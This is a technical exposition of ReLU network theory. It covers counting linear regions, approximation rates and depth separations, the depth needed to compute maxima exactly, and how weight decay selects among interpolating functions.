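They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions exactly on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts began near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons. They fell slightly and then recovered, changing little overall during 20 passes through the data. Along lines through the origin and one training image, the count stayed close to N. The networks reached test accuracies of 95 to 98%.

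Digit recognition might not need many regions, so they also designed tasks that should benefit from more. In one, they replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which forces a network to memorize. In another, a network with three layers of 32 neurons had to learn random yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane. More memorization led to more regions, but the count never exceeded a small multiple of its starting value. When the task became too hard, training failed before the count rose any further. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made no large difference.

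These networks are small, so the experiments cannot rule out different behaviour in much larger ones, but they make it unlikely that ordinary training comes near the theoretical maximum. Goujon and colleagues prove a similar result for general piecewise linear activations. Under their assumptions, the expected density of regions along a one-dimensional path grows no faster than the product of depth, width and the number of pieces in the activation function.

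Hanin and Rolnick found that depth does not typically multiply the number of regions, but that number can still be enormous. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) notes that image networks often have at least 1,000 inputs, and the number of inputs is the exponent in the formula. A single layer of 10,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs has more than 10^1,400 regions. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, as Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST networks did, the bound of 2ᴺ rules out no possible count.

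The maximum number of regions is therefore a poor measure of what a trained network does. Training is very unlikely to find weights that reach it, and it is far higher for a deep network than for a shallow one, even though their actual counts may be nearly equal. The actual count is not much more informative about learning, since it barely changes while a network goes from guessing to recognizing digits. Training changes where the boundaries lie and the affine map on each region, so later work has concentrated on particular parts of the input space.

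### Exact regions on a slice

SplineCam, the program that Humayun and colleagues published in 2023, computes every region that meets a chosen polygon in a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The slice might be the plane through three training images. The computation proceeds one layer at a time:

1. Each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line in the slice. The program finds all the points where these lines meet each other or the polygon's edges, sorts the points along each line, and joins neighbouring points to form a graph.
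2. It then finds the faces of the graph. Starting from an edge on the polygon's border, it searches for the shortest path through the graph that joins the two ends of that edge. The path and the edge together enclose one face. The program repeats the search from the other edges of the face, using each interior edge twice because it has a face on either side.
3. Inside each face, the first layer computes a known affine map Ax + c. Substituting this map into the equation of a second-layer neuron, w · (Ax + c) + b = 0, gives the line along which that neuron switches within the face. The folded boundary of the three-neuron network came from the same substitution.
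4. These new lines divide the face into smaller ones, and the program repeats the procedure for each later layer.

The result is exact up to rounding. Because every region is convex, it meets the plane in at most one piece, so the number of faces equals the number of regions that the polygon meets. With n lines, the amount of computation grows roughly as n². For a one-layer network with 1,000 neurons and 8,002 inputs, SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 regions. It is slower on large networks such as VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions.

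Restricting the computation to a plane makes it feasible but leaves out almost all of the input space. A plane through three photographs consists mostly of blends that don't look like photographs, and the boundaries nearest to an image may lie in directions outside the plane. SplineCam also requires piecewise linear activation functions.

### Exact regions in more dimensions

AffineLens, the program by Wei and colleagues, works in the full input space. The user chooses a bounded part of that space, such as a cube, and the program finds which first-layer hyperplanes cross it using linear programming, a method for optimizing a linear function under linear constraints. The program identifies the region around a starting point, crosses each wall to reach the neighbouring regions, and continues until it finds no new ones. It then repeats the search inside each region to find how the next layer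 divides it. Wei and colleagues prove that this finds every region, because inside a convex set any piece can be reached from any other by crossing shared walls.

Finding every region of a network with L layers of n neurons and d inputs takes a number of linear programs that grows, in the worst case, as L·n^(dL+1). Wei and colleagues report exact counts for networks with two to five inputs, including 2,149,855 regions for a network with five inputs and one layer of 64 neurons. For image classifiers, they return to two-dimensional views, in which convolutional networks show more regular, grid-like patterns than fully connected ones.

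Their counts also provide a check on Hanin and Rolnick's conclusion. Wei and colleagues varied width and depth in separate experiments, but three of their architectures have 64 neurons in total. After 5,000 passes through the training data, the numbers of regions were:

| Arrangement | Three inputs | Four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 64 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
| Two layers of 32 | 12,442 | 256,653 |
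| Four layers of 16 | 10,524 | 163,502 |

Rearranging the same neurons into more layers changes the number of regions by less than a factor of two and in no consistent direction. Doubling the neurons in a single layer from 32 to 64, with three inputs, multiplies the count by 8.5, close to the 2³ = 8 that the typical formula predicts. Wei and colleagues kept the width of each layer fixed in the experiment from which they conclude that depth greatly increases expressive capacity, so their deeper networks also had more neurons. The table suggests that the number of neurons matters more than their arrangement, although it combines separate experiments on small networks.

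In another of their experiments, the number of regions changed more during training than Hanin and Rolnick saw. The networks were trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and their region counts rose two- to fourfold between pass 100 and pass 5,000, which is still far from exponential growth. Networks with skip connections had more regions than the same networks without them (21,263 against 7,026 in the largest case). These counts cover only a fixed window around the data, so they can rise as boundaries move into the window even if the total over the whole plane stays the same.

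### Estimating density near a point

Neither program can count all the regions around a photograph in its thousands of dimensions. It is simpler to measure the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. Inside a region, the input u of each neuron is an affine function of x, so this distance is the smallest value of |u(x)|/‖∇u(x)‖ over all the neurons. Hanin and Rolnick computed it at 10,000 random points with the same pixel means and variances as MNIST images. The average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. Two inputs closer together than this usually lie in the same region, so the average is a rough guide to how far an image must move before its class can change. But individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, and the distance to the nearest boundary does not show how many other boundaries are nearby.

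The estimator of local complexity by Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, counts the neurons whose boundaries pass through a small neighbourhood. For a point x, it works as follows:

1. Draw P random directions of length 1, all perpendicular to each other, and move a distance r forwards and backwards along each. The resulting 2P points are the corners of a cross-polytope, a shape that is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three.
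2. Compute the input of every first-layer neuron at every corner. If a neuron's input is positive at some corners and negative at others, its hyperplane cuts the cross-polytope. Count these neurons.
3. Pass the corners through the first layer, activation function included, and repeat the count for the second layer with the transformed corners. Continue through the network.

In the three-neuron network, with r = 0.5 and the two coordinate axes as directions, the corners around the point (1.1, 1) are (1.6, 1), (0.6, 1), (1.1, 1.5) and (1.1, 0.5). The input of h₁ is positive at all four, so h₁ does not count. The input of h₂ is 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and 0.6, so h₂ counts because its input changes sign. The output neuron receives 1.2, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so it counts as well, and the local complexity is 2.

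The diamond contains four regions because the two boundaries cross inside it. If they did not cross, there would be only three. The estimator counts boundaries because counting regions would take too much computation. Just 25 hyperplanes can divide a 25-dimensional neighbourhood into as many as 2²⁵ regions, or about 34 million. More boundaries generally mean more regions, so Humayun and colleagues use the number of boundaries as a proxy for the number of regions.

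### How far to trust the estimate

In the first layer the count is exact for the chosen cross-polytope, since an affine function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners. Later layers introduce an error because the first layer folds the neighbourhood, while the estimator tracks only the corners and treats their convex hull as the neighbourhood's image. For example, suppose the neighbourhood is the segment from −1 to 1 and the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A second-layer neuron that receives their sum minus 0.5 has the input |x| − 0.5. This input is 0.5 at both ends of the segment, so the estimator does not count the neuron, but it is negative in the middle, so the neuron switches twice.

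If the estimator's count is wrong, it is too low. A neuron's input is a continuous function of x, so if it has opposite signs at two corners, it must equal zero somewhere between them. Every neuron the estimator counts therefore has a boundary inside the neighbourhood.

The number of boundaries the estimator misses depends on how strongly the layers distort the neighbourhood. Humayun and colleagues measured this distortion by treating the neighbourhood's corners as a graph and tracking its average eccentricity, where a corner's eccentricity is its distance along the graph's edges to the farthest corner. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for larger radii and stayed low for r up to 0.014. They used r = 0.005 and P = 25 in most experiments, but reduced r to 0.0001 for a ResNet18, a deeper image classifier with skip connections,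 on a dataset of larger photographs.

They chose a small number of directions, P = 25, because the count in a randomly initialized network rises with P at first and then levels off. Even so, 25 directions explore little of the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR10 images. A random direction in so many dimensions runs nearly parallel to any given hyperplane, and even the best of 25 typically moves towards the hyperplane by only about 4% of its length. With r = 0.005, the estimator therefore detects a first-layer boundary only if the boundary passes within roughly 0.0002 of the image. Changing r, P or the number of inputs changes what the estimator can detect, so counts from different settings are not directly comparable.

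In one of several checks, Humayun and colleagues applied the estimator to a 50-layer linear network without biases, where all the hyperplanes pass through the origin. The estimator found every hyperplane there using only two directions, but this test is easy because opposite corners always give every neuron opposite signs in such a network. Their comparison with SplineCam is more informative. They trained a network with three layers of 200 neurons on MNIST and applied both methods around 500 training images at 20 stages of training. The estimator's boundary count and SplineCam's region count rose and fell together. This supports using the estimator to follow one network over time, as they do in their study of late improvements in robustness, but it does not show that the estimator can rank different architectures.

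Even an exact count of regions would not measure how much the function's slope changes at each boundary. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, point out that two functions with the same number of regions can be nonlinear to very different degrees, depending on the slopes, the offsets and the sizes of the regions. For example, a function whose slope changes from 1 to 1.01 at its only boundary has two regions, as does one whose slope changes from 1 to −1, but the first is almost straight.

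Gamba and colleagues instead estimate nonlinearity along lines through the input space, using the affine map and size of each region. Local complexity does not measure the maps or the sizes. If the count around an image falls during training, fewer neurons switch near it, but the function can bend more sharply at the boundaries that remain.

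## How well these networks approximate functions and what depth adds

Each affine piece of a network is flat, so the number and placement of the pieces limit how closely the network can follow a curved function. Approximation theory addresses three questions about a target function: whether networks can approximate it to within any chosen distance, how fast the error falls as the network grows, and whether some network can equal it exactly.

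ReLU networks can approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as we like, and deep ones do so very efficiently. But no ReLU network equals x² there, because the network's output is piecewise affine and no part of a parabola is straight. Unless stated otherwise, error means the largest gap between the network's output and the target anywhere on the domain.

### Universal approximation

For functions of one variable, the proof that networks can approximate any continuous target is short. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal parts and join the target's values at the division points with straight segments. Because the target is continuous, the error goes to zero as N grows. A network with one hidden layer computes this chain of segments as

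f(0) + s₁ReLU(x) + (s₂ − s₁)ReLU(x − t₁) + (s₃ − s₂)ReLU(x − t₂) + …,

where sᵢ is the slope of the i-th segment and tᵢ is the point where that segment ends. Each neuron after the first adds one change of slope.

Universal approximation theorems extend this to any number of inputs on a bounded domain. Cybenko and others proved the early versions in 1989, and Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that any activation function of the usual kind works unless it is a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a one-layer network with an activation of degree k can compute only polynomials of degree k or less, however many neurons it has.

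The universal approximation theorem is too general to help in choosing between architectures. Sigmoid and ReLU networks are both universal, whether they have one hidden layer or fifty, and so are polynomials. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of neurons needed. Only the approximation rate, which is how quickly the error falls as neurons are added, can show whether one design needs fewer neurons than another.

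### The rate in one dimension

If a straight segment joins two points on a smooth curve f that are a horizontal distance h apart, the gap between the curve and the segment is at most h²/8 times the largest value of |f″| between the points. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses this standard formula. With N equal pieces on the unit interval, h is 1/N, so the error is at most max|f″|/(8N²). Doubling the number of pieces divides this bound by four.

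When N linear pieces approximate x² on [0, 1], the maximum error cannot shrink faster than 1/N². The best straight line over an interval of length h has a maximum error of h²/8. At least one of the N pieces has length 1/N or more, so the overall error is at least 1/(8N²). Connecting equally spaced points on the parabola with straight lines gives an error of 1/(4N²), and lowering all the lines by 1/(8N²) reduces the error to the minimum.

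Free knots reduce the error when the curvature varies. The error on a piece of length h grows with h²|f″|, so the pieces have equal errors when their lengths are proportional to 1/√|f″|. This puts the knots closest together where the curve bends most. For a smooth target, the error with N pieces is then about (∫√|f″| dx)²/(8N²), which still falls as 1/N² but has a smaller constant than with evenly spaced knots.

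When the target bends sharply, spacing the breakpoints unevenly can make the error fall faster as pieces are added. The square root √x is infinitely steep at 0, and approximating it on [0, 1] with N pieces of equal width gives an error of 1/(4√N), or 0.079 for ten pieces. Moving the breakpoints to (i/N)⁴ brings the error below 1/(2N²), or 0.005 for ten pieces. Reaching 0.005 with pieces of equal width takes 2,500 pieces.

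A one-layer ReLU network can place its knots freely, because the neuron ReLU(wx + b) bends at −b/w and training adjusts both w and b. But a network with n neurons has at most n knots, so its error in approximating x² cannot fall faster than 1/n².

### The tent map

Composing layers can produce many more bends than there are neurons. The tent map

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Now apply g to its own output. While x covers the left half of the interval, g(x) covers the whole interval once, so g(g(x)) traces a complete tent. While x covers the right half, g(x) runs back over the interval and g(g(x)) traces a second tent. Every further composition doubles the number of tents. After m compositions, the function gₘ is a sawtooth with 2ᵐ affine pieces of slope 2ᵐ or −2ᵐ, and the network has m hidden layers of two neurons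 each.

A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many neurons even to approximate this sawtooth. The sawtooth has 2ᵐ⁻¹ teeth, and a network with fewer bends than that is straight across at least one whole tooth. A straight line cannot lie below ½ at both ends of the tooth and above ½ in the middle, so the network's error is at least ½, no better than the constant function ½. For m = 20, the deep network has 40 neurons, while a one-layer network needs at least 524,288 to get its error below ½.

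A few extra layers reduce this number, but for fixed L the width must still grow exponentially with m, because a network with L hidden layers of w neurons cuts a line into at most (w + 1)ᴸ pieces. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, credits Telgarsky with this method of proving that depth matters by counting regions along a line, but notes as a weakness that the target becomes exponentially steep as the depth grows. At m = 20 the slopes exceed one million, and few learning problems have targets that steep.

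### Squares and products

Dmitry Yarotsky used the same sawtooth to approximate x², which is smooth and has a slope of at most 2 on the unit interval. His approximation starts with the line y = x, which lies above the parabola between 0 and 1. The gap is largest at the midpoint, where it is ½ − ¼ = ¼. Subtracting g(x)/4 removes the gap there and leaves two line segments whose endpoints lie on the parabola.

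On each half, the parabola again sags below its segment. The sag at the middle is h²/4 for a segment of length h, and it doesn't depend on where the segment lies, because the second derivative of x² is constant. Both halves therefore need the same correction, a tent of height 1/16, and g₂(x)/16 supplies the two tents together. Continuing in this way gives

x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ.

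The right-hand side joins points on the parabola with 2ᵐ line segments of equal width, so its largest error is 2^(−2m−2). For m = 1 at x = ¼, g₁ is ½ and the formula gives ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛. The true square is 1/16, so the error is 1/16, which equals the predicted maximum. For m = 3 the largest error is 1/256.

Each layer computes the next sawtooth from the previous one, so the network never has to build any of them from scratch. On the unit interval three neurons per layer are enough. Two compute the tent map and one carries the running total, which a ReLU passes on unchanged because it is never negative. (*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* allows a width of five.)

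| Hidden layers | Affine pieces | Error | Neurons, at three per layer | Neurons with one hidden layer for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/16 | 3 | at least 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/256 | 9 | at least 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/4,096 | 15 | at least 22 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/4,194,304 | 30 | at least 724 |

Depth greatly reduces the number of neurons needed for high accuracy, because a deep network's error falls by a factor of four with every three neurons added. It doesn't reduce the number needed for low accuracy.

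Squares also give products, through the identity

xy = 2((x + y)/2)² − x²/2 − y²/2.

Three squaring networks side by side therefore approximate a product. Each overestimates its square by between 0 and δ, so the error of the product lies between −δ and 2δ. With three layers, the error is at most 1/128 in absolute value. Networks can approximate polynomials by repeating this product to form powers and then summing them.

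### Smooth functions of many variables

In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016), Yarotsky applied these products to functions of d variables on the unit cube that have n bounded derivatives. The calculation behind his rate goes as follows. Place a grid on the cube with N points along each side. Near each grid point, replace the target by its Taylor polynomial of degree n − 1, and blend neighbouring polynomials by multiplying each with a piecewise affine bump. The Taylor error is of order N⁻ⁿ, so an error of ε requires N to be of order ε^(−1/n). The grid then has about ε^(−d/n) points, and each of them needs a few product networks of about ln(1/ε) neurons. The total size is of order

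ε^(−d/n) · ln(1/ε),

with a depth of order ln(1/ε).

The exponent d/n causes the curse of dimensionality, because the required network size grows exponentially with the number of inputs d. For a function with n = 2 derivatives and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the size is about 10 for one input, 10¹⁰ for ten inputs, and 10⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. More derivatives would reduce the size, but n has to grow along with d to keep it from growing this fast.

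The exponential saving for x² disappears for general smooth functions because they need different corrections in different places, and the network has to store them all. The parabola needs the same correction everywhere at a given scale, so a network can compute one tent and reuse it. If the depth grows no faster than a power of ln(1/ε), the size must be at least of order ε^(−d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Yarotsky proved that the size must be at least of order ε^(−d/(2n)) at any depth, so extra depth can at most halve the exponent.

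Depth still has to grow with the accuracy if the width is to stay small. Even approximating x² to within an error ε takes about ε^(−1/2) linear pieces, and a network with L hidden layers of width w can make at most (w + 1)ᴸ of them. If L is fixed, the width must therefore be at least of order ε^(−1/(2L)).

### The price of the fastest rates

Yarotsky later showed that very deep networks can halve the exponent in the number of weights needed for a given error. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) restates his 2018 theorem for continuous functions. For targets with d inputs and slopes of at most 1, networks with W weights and depth proportional to W reach an error of order W^(−2/d), while interpolation on a fixed grid reaches only W^(−1/d). With two inputs, halving the error takes about twice as many weights at the faster rate and four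 times as many at the slower one.

A set of test functions reveals a drawback of the faster rate. Each function is a sum of pyramid-shaped bumps, one in each of the kᵈ small cubes that make up the unit cube. Before scaling, every bump has height 1/(2k) and slope 1. Each is then multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1, so all these functions have slopes of at most 1.

Suppose a rule chooses W weights for each such function, the weights vary continuously with the function, and kᵈ exceeds W. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem states that a continuous map from a sphere in n + 1 dimensions to n-dimensional space sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. So for some f with at least one full-height bump, the rule assigns the same weights to f and −f. These two functions differ by 1/k at the top of that bump, so the network's error on one of them is at least 1/(2k). Taking kᵈ just above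 W makes this lower bound about ½W^(−1/d). Therefore no continuous rule can beat the slower rate over all these functions, whatever the architecture.

A network can get around this limit by packing many values of the target into the digits of a single weight. Later layers then read the digits one at a time by repeated doubling, much as the tent map does. But the binary numbers 0.0111 and 0.1000 are neighbours that differ in every digit after the point, so a tiny change in the target can change every digit that encodes it and make the weights jump.

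The number of bits per weight also limits how small the error can be. Giving each bump a coefficient of 1 or −1 produces 2^(kᵈ) functions. Any two of them differ by 1/k somewhere, so no network can approximate both with an error below 1/(2k), and each function needs its own network. With b bits per weight, a given architecture has at most 2^(bW) networks, so bW must be at least kᵈ. For an error of order W^(−2/d), kᵈ is of order W², so b must grow in proportion to W. At a fixed precision, such as 16 or 32 bits, the error cannot fall faster than order W^(−1/d).

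The approximation of x² has no such problem. An error δ in the first sawtooth grows to at most 2ˢ⁻¹δ in gₛ, but the formula divides gₛ by 4ˢ. Summed over all s, these errors change the output by at most δ/2.

The continuity argument suggests but does not quite prove that training is limited to the slower rate. If the activation function and the loss are smooth, gradient descent with fixed starting weights and a fixed number of steps is a continuous function of the training targets, so the limit applies. With ReLUs, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Even so, a training method that relied on these jumps to beat the slower rate would produce completely different weights when the data changed by slight noise.

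### How many layers exact representation needs

Every piecewise affine function is the output of some ReLU network. The number of hidden layers that network needs, if they can be any width, was unknown until October 2026.

Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that any piecewise affine function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 affine functions. So if a network of some depth can compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers, a network of the same depth can compute any piecewise affine function of n inputs by computing all the terms in parallel and adding them.

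One hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with x₁ itself written as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁). For more numbers, each layer can compare the remaining values in pairs and pass on the larger of each pair. Consequently, ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up) are enough for any piecewise affine function of n inputs. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Arora and colleagues (2018). For 784 inputs, ten hidden layers are enough.

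A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers exactly, as Mukherjee and Basu proved in 2017. A lemma in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) gives a quick way to see this. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, if f is computed by such a network, then f(v) − f(−v) is linear in v near the origin. For f = max(0, x₁, x₂) and small t > 0, this difference equals t at (t, 0), (0, t) and (t, t), but linearity would require it to be 2t at (t, t).

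Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that the tournament is optimal, so that the maximum of five numbers would need three hidden layers. Others proved the conjecture for networks with restricted weights, such as integers. Bakaev and colleagues then disproved it for general weights with an explicit formula:

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

The terms are

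P₁ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄))

Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄)

R₁₃ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₃, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄).

The other R terms replace x₁ + x₃ with the pair in their subscripts. P₂ comes from P₁ by exchanging x₁ and x₂, P₃ by exchanging the pair (x₁, x₂) with (x₃, x₄), and P₄ from P₃ by exchanging x₃ and x₄.

Each term takes two hidden layers to compute. The first computes maxima of pairs, and the second compares two sums of those maxima. A tournament never adds maxima before comparing them. If x₁ is the largest input, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other terms cancel, because P₂ = R₂₃, P₃ = R₁₃, P₄ = R₁₄ and Q = R₂₄. For the inputs (8, 1, 5, 3, 2), the nine terms in order are 16, 9, 13, 11, 9, 13, 11, 9 and 9. The first five add up to 58 and the last four to 42, and half the difference is 8. If x₅ is the largest, every term equals 2x₅, and the formula gives (10x₅ − 8x₅)/2 = x₅.

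Bakaev and colleagues applied the formula repeatedly to reduce the number of layers from a base-2 to a base-3 logarithm. Rueß, Averkov and colleagues extended the method by computer in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (July 2026). They searched for combinations of terms that each compare two sums of pairwise maxima. Since the maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, they could average each term over all orderings and check the result only on sorted inputs. This reduced the problem to a finite system of linear equations, which they solved in exact arithmetic for up to twelve inputs. They conjectured that two hidden layers are always enough.

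Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved that conjecture three months later.

| Result | Hidden layers for the maximum of n numbers | Most numbers with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, 2018 | ⌈log₂ n⌉ | 4 |
| Bakaev and colleagues, 2025 | ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 | 5 |
| Rueß and colleagues, July 2026 | ⌈log₆(n/2)⌉ + 1 | 12 |
| Brunck and colleagues, October 2026 | 2 | no limit |

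Their proof translates functions into polytopes, which are solids with flat faces in any number of dimensions. A polytope P corresponds to the function that maps x to the largest value of p · x over the points p in P. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex, the generalization of a triangle. One hidden layer can compute the functions that correspond to parallelepipeds, and two can compute those that correspond to pyramids with parallelepiped bases. Brunck and colleagues showed that a signed combination of such pyramids equals the simplex, apart from pieces of lower dimension. Those pieces correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, so the proof handles them by induction.

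The result appears in a recent preprint, but the evidence for it is strong. The preprint gives two different proofs, and an AI coding system translated one of them into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Brunck and colleagues checked that the Lean definitions and statements matched their own. They also know of two more proofs by other mathematicians.

### What two layers cost

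Collapsing a network to two hidden layers can make it very wide. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives explicit widths for a network that computes the maximum of N numbers, with the first layer of order N² and the second of order 2^(O(N log N)). For ten numbers, the formula gives 56 neurons in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. A tournament network, which compares the numbers in pairs over successive rounds, needs a total of 31 neurons across four hidden layers.

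Zimmermann's widths are an upper limit, so much smaller networks with two hidden layers may exist. Safran proved that the wider of the two layers must have roughly d²/8 neurons to compute the maximum of d numbers. For 100 numbers that is at least 1,224 neurons, whereas the widest layer of a seven-layer tournament has 150. The proof uses the pairs of inputs that the first layer compares. If that layer is too narrow, there are three inputs that no neuron compares with one another, and fixing the other inputs at suitable values turns the layer into an affine map. The one remaining hidden layer would then have to compute the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible. Safran's lower limit falls to order d^(4/3) with three hidden layers and order d^(8/7) with four. Depth therefore saves neurons for a function whose slope never exceeds 1, which could not be shown with the sawtooth argument.

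The required depth also depends on which weights are allowed. Brunck and colleagues allow arbitrary fractions, and their proof by explicit cancellation divides by n!. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert had shown that if a prime p divides none of the weights' denominators, computing the maximum of n numbers takes at least ⌈logₚ n⌉ hidden layers. So in a network that computes the maximum of 100 numbers with two hidden layers, each of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 must divide at least one weight's denominator.

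Floating-point numbers, which computers use to store weights, have only powers of two in their denominators. Setting p = 3 therefore shows that no network with such weights can represent the maximum of ten or more numbers exactly with two hidden layers, even if the computer evaluates it without rounding. The 2025 construction uses only such weights and comes within one layer of the limit for them, so the older logarithmic result is close to the best possible on an actual computer.

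With integer weights, no network can compute a maximum in fewer hidden layers than the tournament uses. Two hidden layers therefore cannot produce the maximum of six numbers, but Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, shows that they can produce twice the maximum. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple they can produce is either two or six, and Cheng does not determine which.

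### From existence to a trained network

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Along a line, the networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained had only about as many pieces as neurons. If that holds for a 30-neuron network trained to compute x², its error is at least about 1/7,200 at any depth, whereas Yarotsky's tent-map construction of the same size has an error of 1/4,194,304. Safran cites significant evidence that such highly oscillating representations are hard to learn efficiently.

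Lower bounds on width or size still apply to trained networks, because they hold for every setting of the weights. For example, a one-layer network with 1,000 neurons cannot follow the sawtooth with 2²⁰ pieces, however much data it is trained on.

Sometimes no choice of weights is best. The two-neuron network n·ReLU(x) − n·ReLU(x − 1/n) rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/n. Its squared distance from a step function, integrated over the line, is 1/(3n), which goes to zero as n grows. ReLU networks are continuous, so none equals the step, and training towards it can reduce the loss forever while the weights grow without limit. This can also happen when the target is continuous. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* gives a piecewise affine function that is a limit of networks with four neurons in their first hidden layer but needs at least five there for an exact representation.

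Approximation theorems also assume that the whole target function is known, while training uses its values at a finite number of points. Balestriero and colleagues note that modern networks have enough neurons to fit their training data almost perfectly, so they differ in how they behave away from those points. Between two neighbouring training points, a network can follow a straight line or a sawtooth with a thousand teeth. Both give zero training error, and universal approximation guarantees that networks can come arbitrarily close to either.

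## Which piecewise affine function training selects

Many piecewise affine functions fit the same training points, so we can predict how a trained network behaves between them only if we know which function training selects. This selection is best understood for training with weight decay, a common penalty that adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. In most of the results below, the penalty excludes the biases.

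### Small weights and small bends

In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each neuron adds v·ReLU(wx − b) to the output. Doubling w and b while halving v leaves this contribution unchanged, because ReLU(2u) = 2ReLU(u), but changes the penalty ½(v² + w²). Among all such rescalings, the penalty is smallest when |v| = |w|, where it equals |v||w|.

The neuron bends the output at x = b/w, changing the slope by v|w|, so its share of the penalty equals the size of that slope change. If no two bends cancel, the smallest penalty for a given set of bends is the sum of the sizes of their slope changes. For a smooth curve f, this sum becomes the integral of |f″|.

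Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) proved in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* that, for networks of unlimited width, the smallest penalty for a function f is the larger of its total slope change and |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|, the absolute value of the sum of its slopes at the far left and far right. The second quantity matters for functions that are nearly straight. For example, f(x) = x has no bends, but the network has to compute it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has a penalty of 2. With a skip connection that adds an unpenalized affine function to the output, only the total slope change counts.

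The rescaling argument also applies inside deep networks. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) explains that when the weights minimize the penalized loss, the incoming and outgoing weight vectors of every ReLU have equal length. Weight decay then acts like a penalty on the product of these lengths, which favours solutions where many neurons have zero weights. The argument does not apply to GELU or SiLU, because doubling their input does not double their output.

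### Fitting three points

Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). These three functions all fit them exactly:

| Function | Slopes from left to right | Total slope change |
|---|---|---|
| One bend, at x = 1 | 1, −1 | 2 |
| Bends at ½, 1 and 1½ | 0, 2, −2, 0 | 8 |
| 1,000 teeth between 0 and 1, then straight | 3 and −1 alternately, ending at −1 | 7,996 |

The sawtooth stays within 0.001 of the function with one bend, but its penalty is about 4,000 times as large. The penalty depends on how sharply a function turns, even when the resulting wiggles are small.

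Every function through these points has a total slope change of at least 2, because its slope must be at least 1 somewhere between 0 and 1, and at most −1 somewhere between 1 and 2. Only the function with one bend reaches this minimum, and a network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x).

Weight decay also makes the function straighter but less accurate. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, the best function equals λ/2 at both outer points and 1 − λ at the middle one, so its total slope change is 2 − 3λ. At λ = ⅔ the bend disappears and the function is constant at ⅓, the mean of the three target values. A penalty on the square of the slope change would shrink the bend but never remove it.

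### When several functions tie

The minimum is often not unique. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), connecting neighbouring points with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, with bends at x = 1 and x = 2. The single neuron 2ReLU(x − 1.5) fits the same points with one bend at x = 1.5, which is not a training input. Both functions have a total slope change of 2. A third function with the same total follows the parabola (x − 1)² between x = 1 and x = 2 and is straight elsewhere. A wide network can approximate it with many small bends.

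Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the data points with straight lines is always one of the minimizers if the slopes beyond the outermost points are suitable. They trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons on ten points, with λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the lowest possible penalty for a perfect fit, 4.35, but computed different functions. Weight decay rules out unnecessary changes in slope, but it does not always determine where the necessary changes occur or how abrupt they are.

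### Representer theorems

A representer theorem shows that a search over an infinite-dimensional space of functions has a solution with a finite description, whose size depends on the number of data points. In classical kernel methods, the solution is a weighted sum of copies of one fixed function, centred on the data points. For ReLU networks, the number and positions of the bends also depend on the data.

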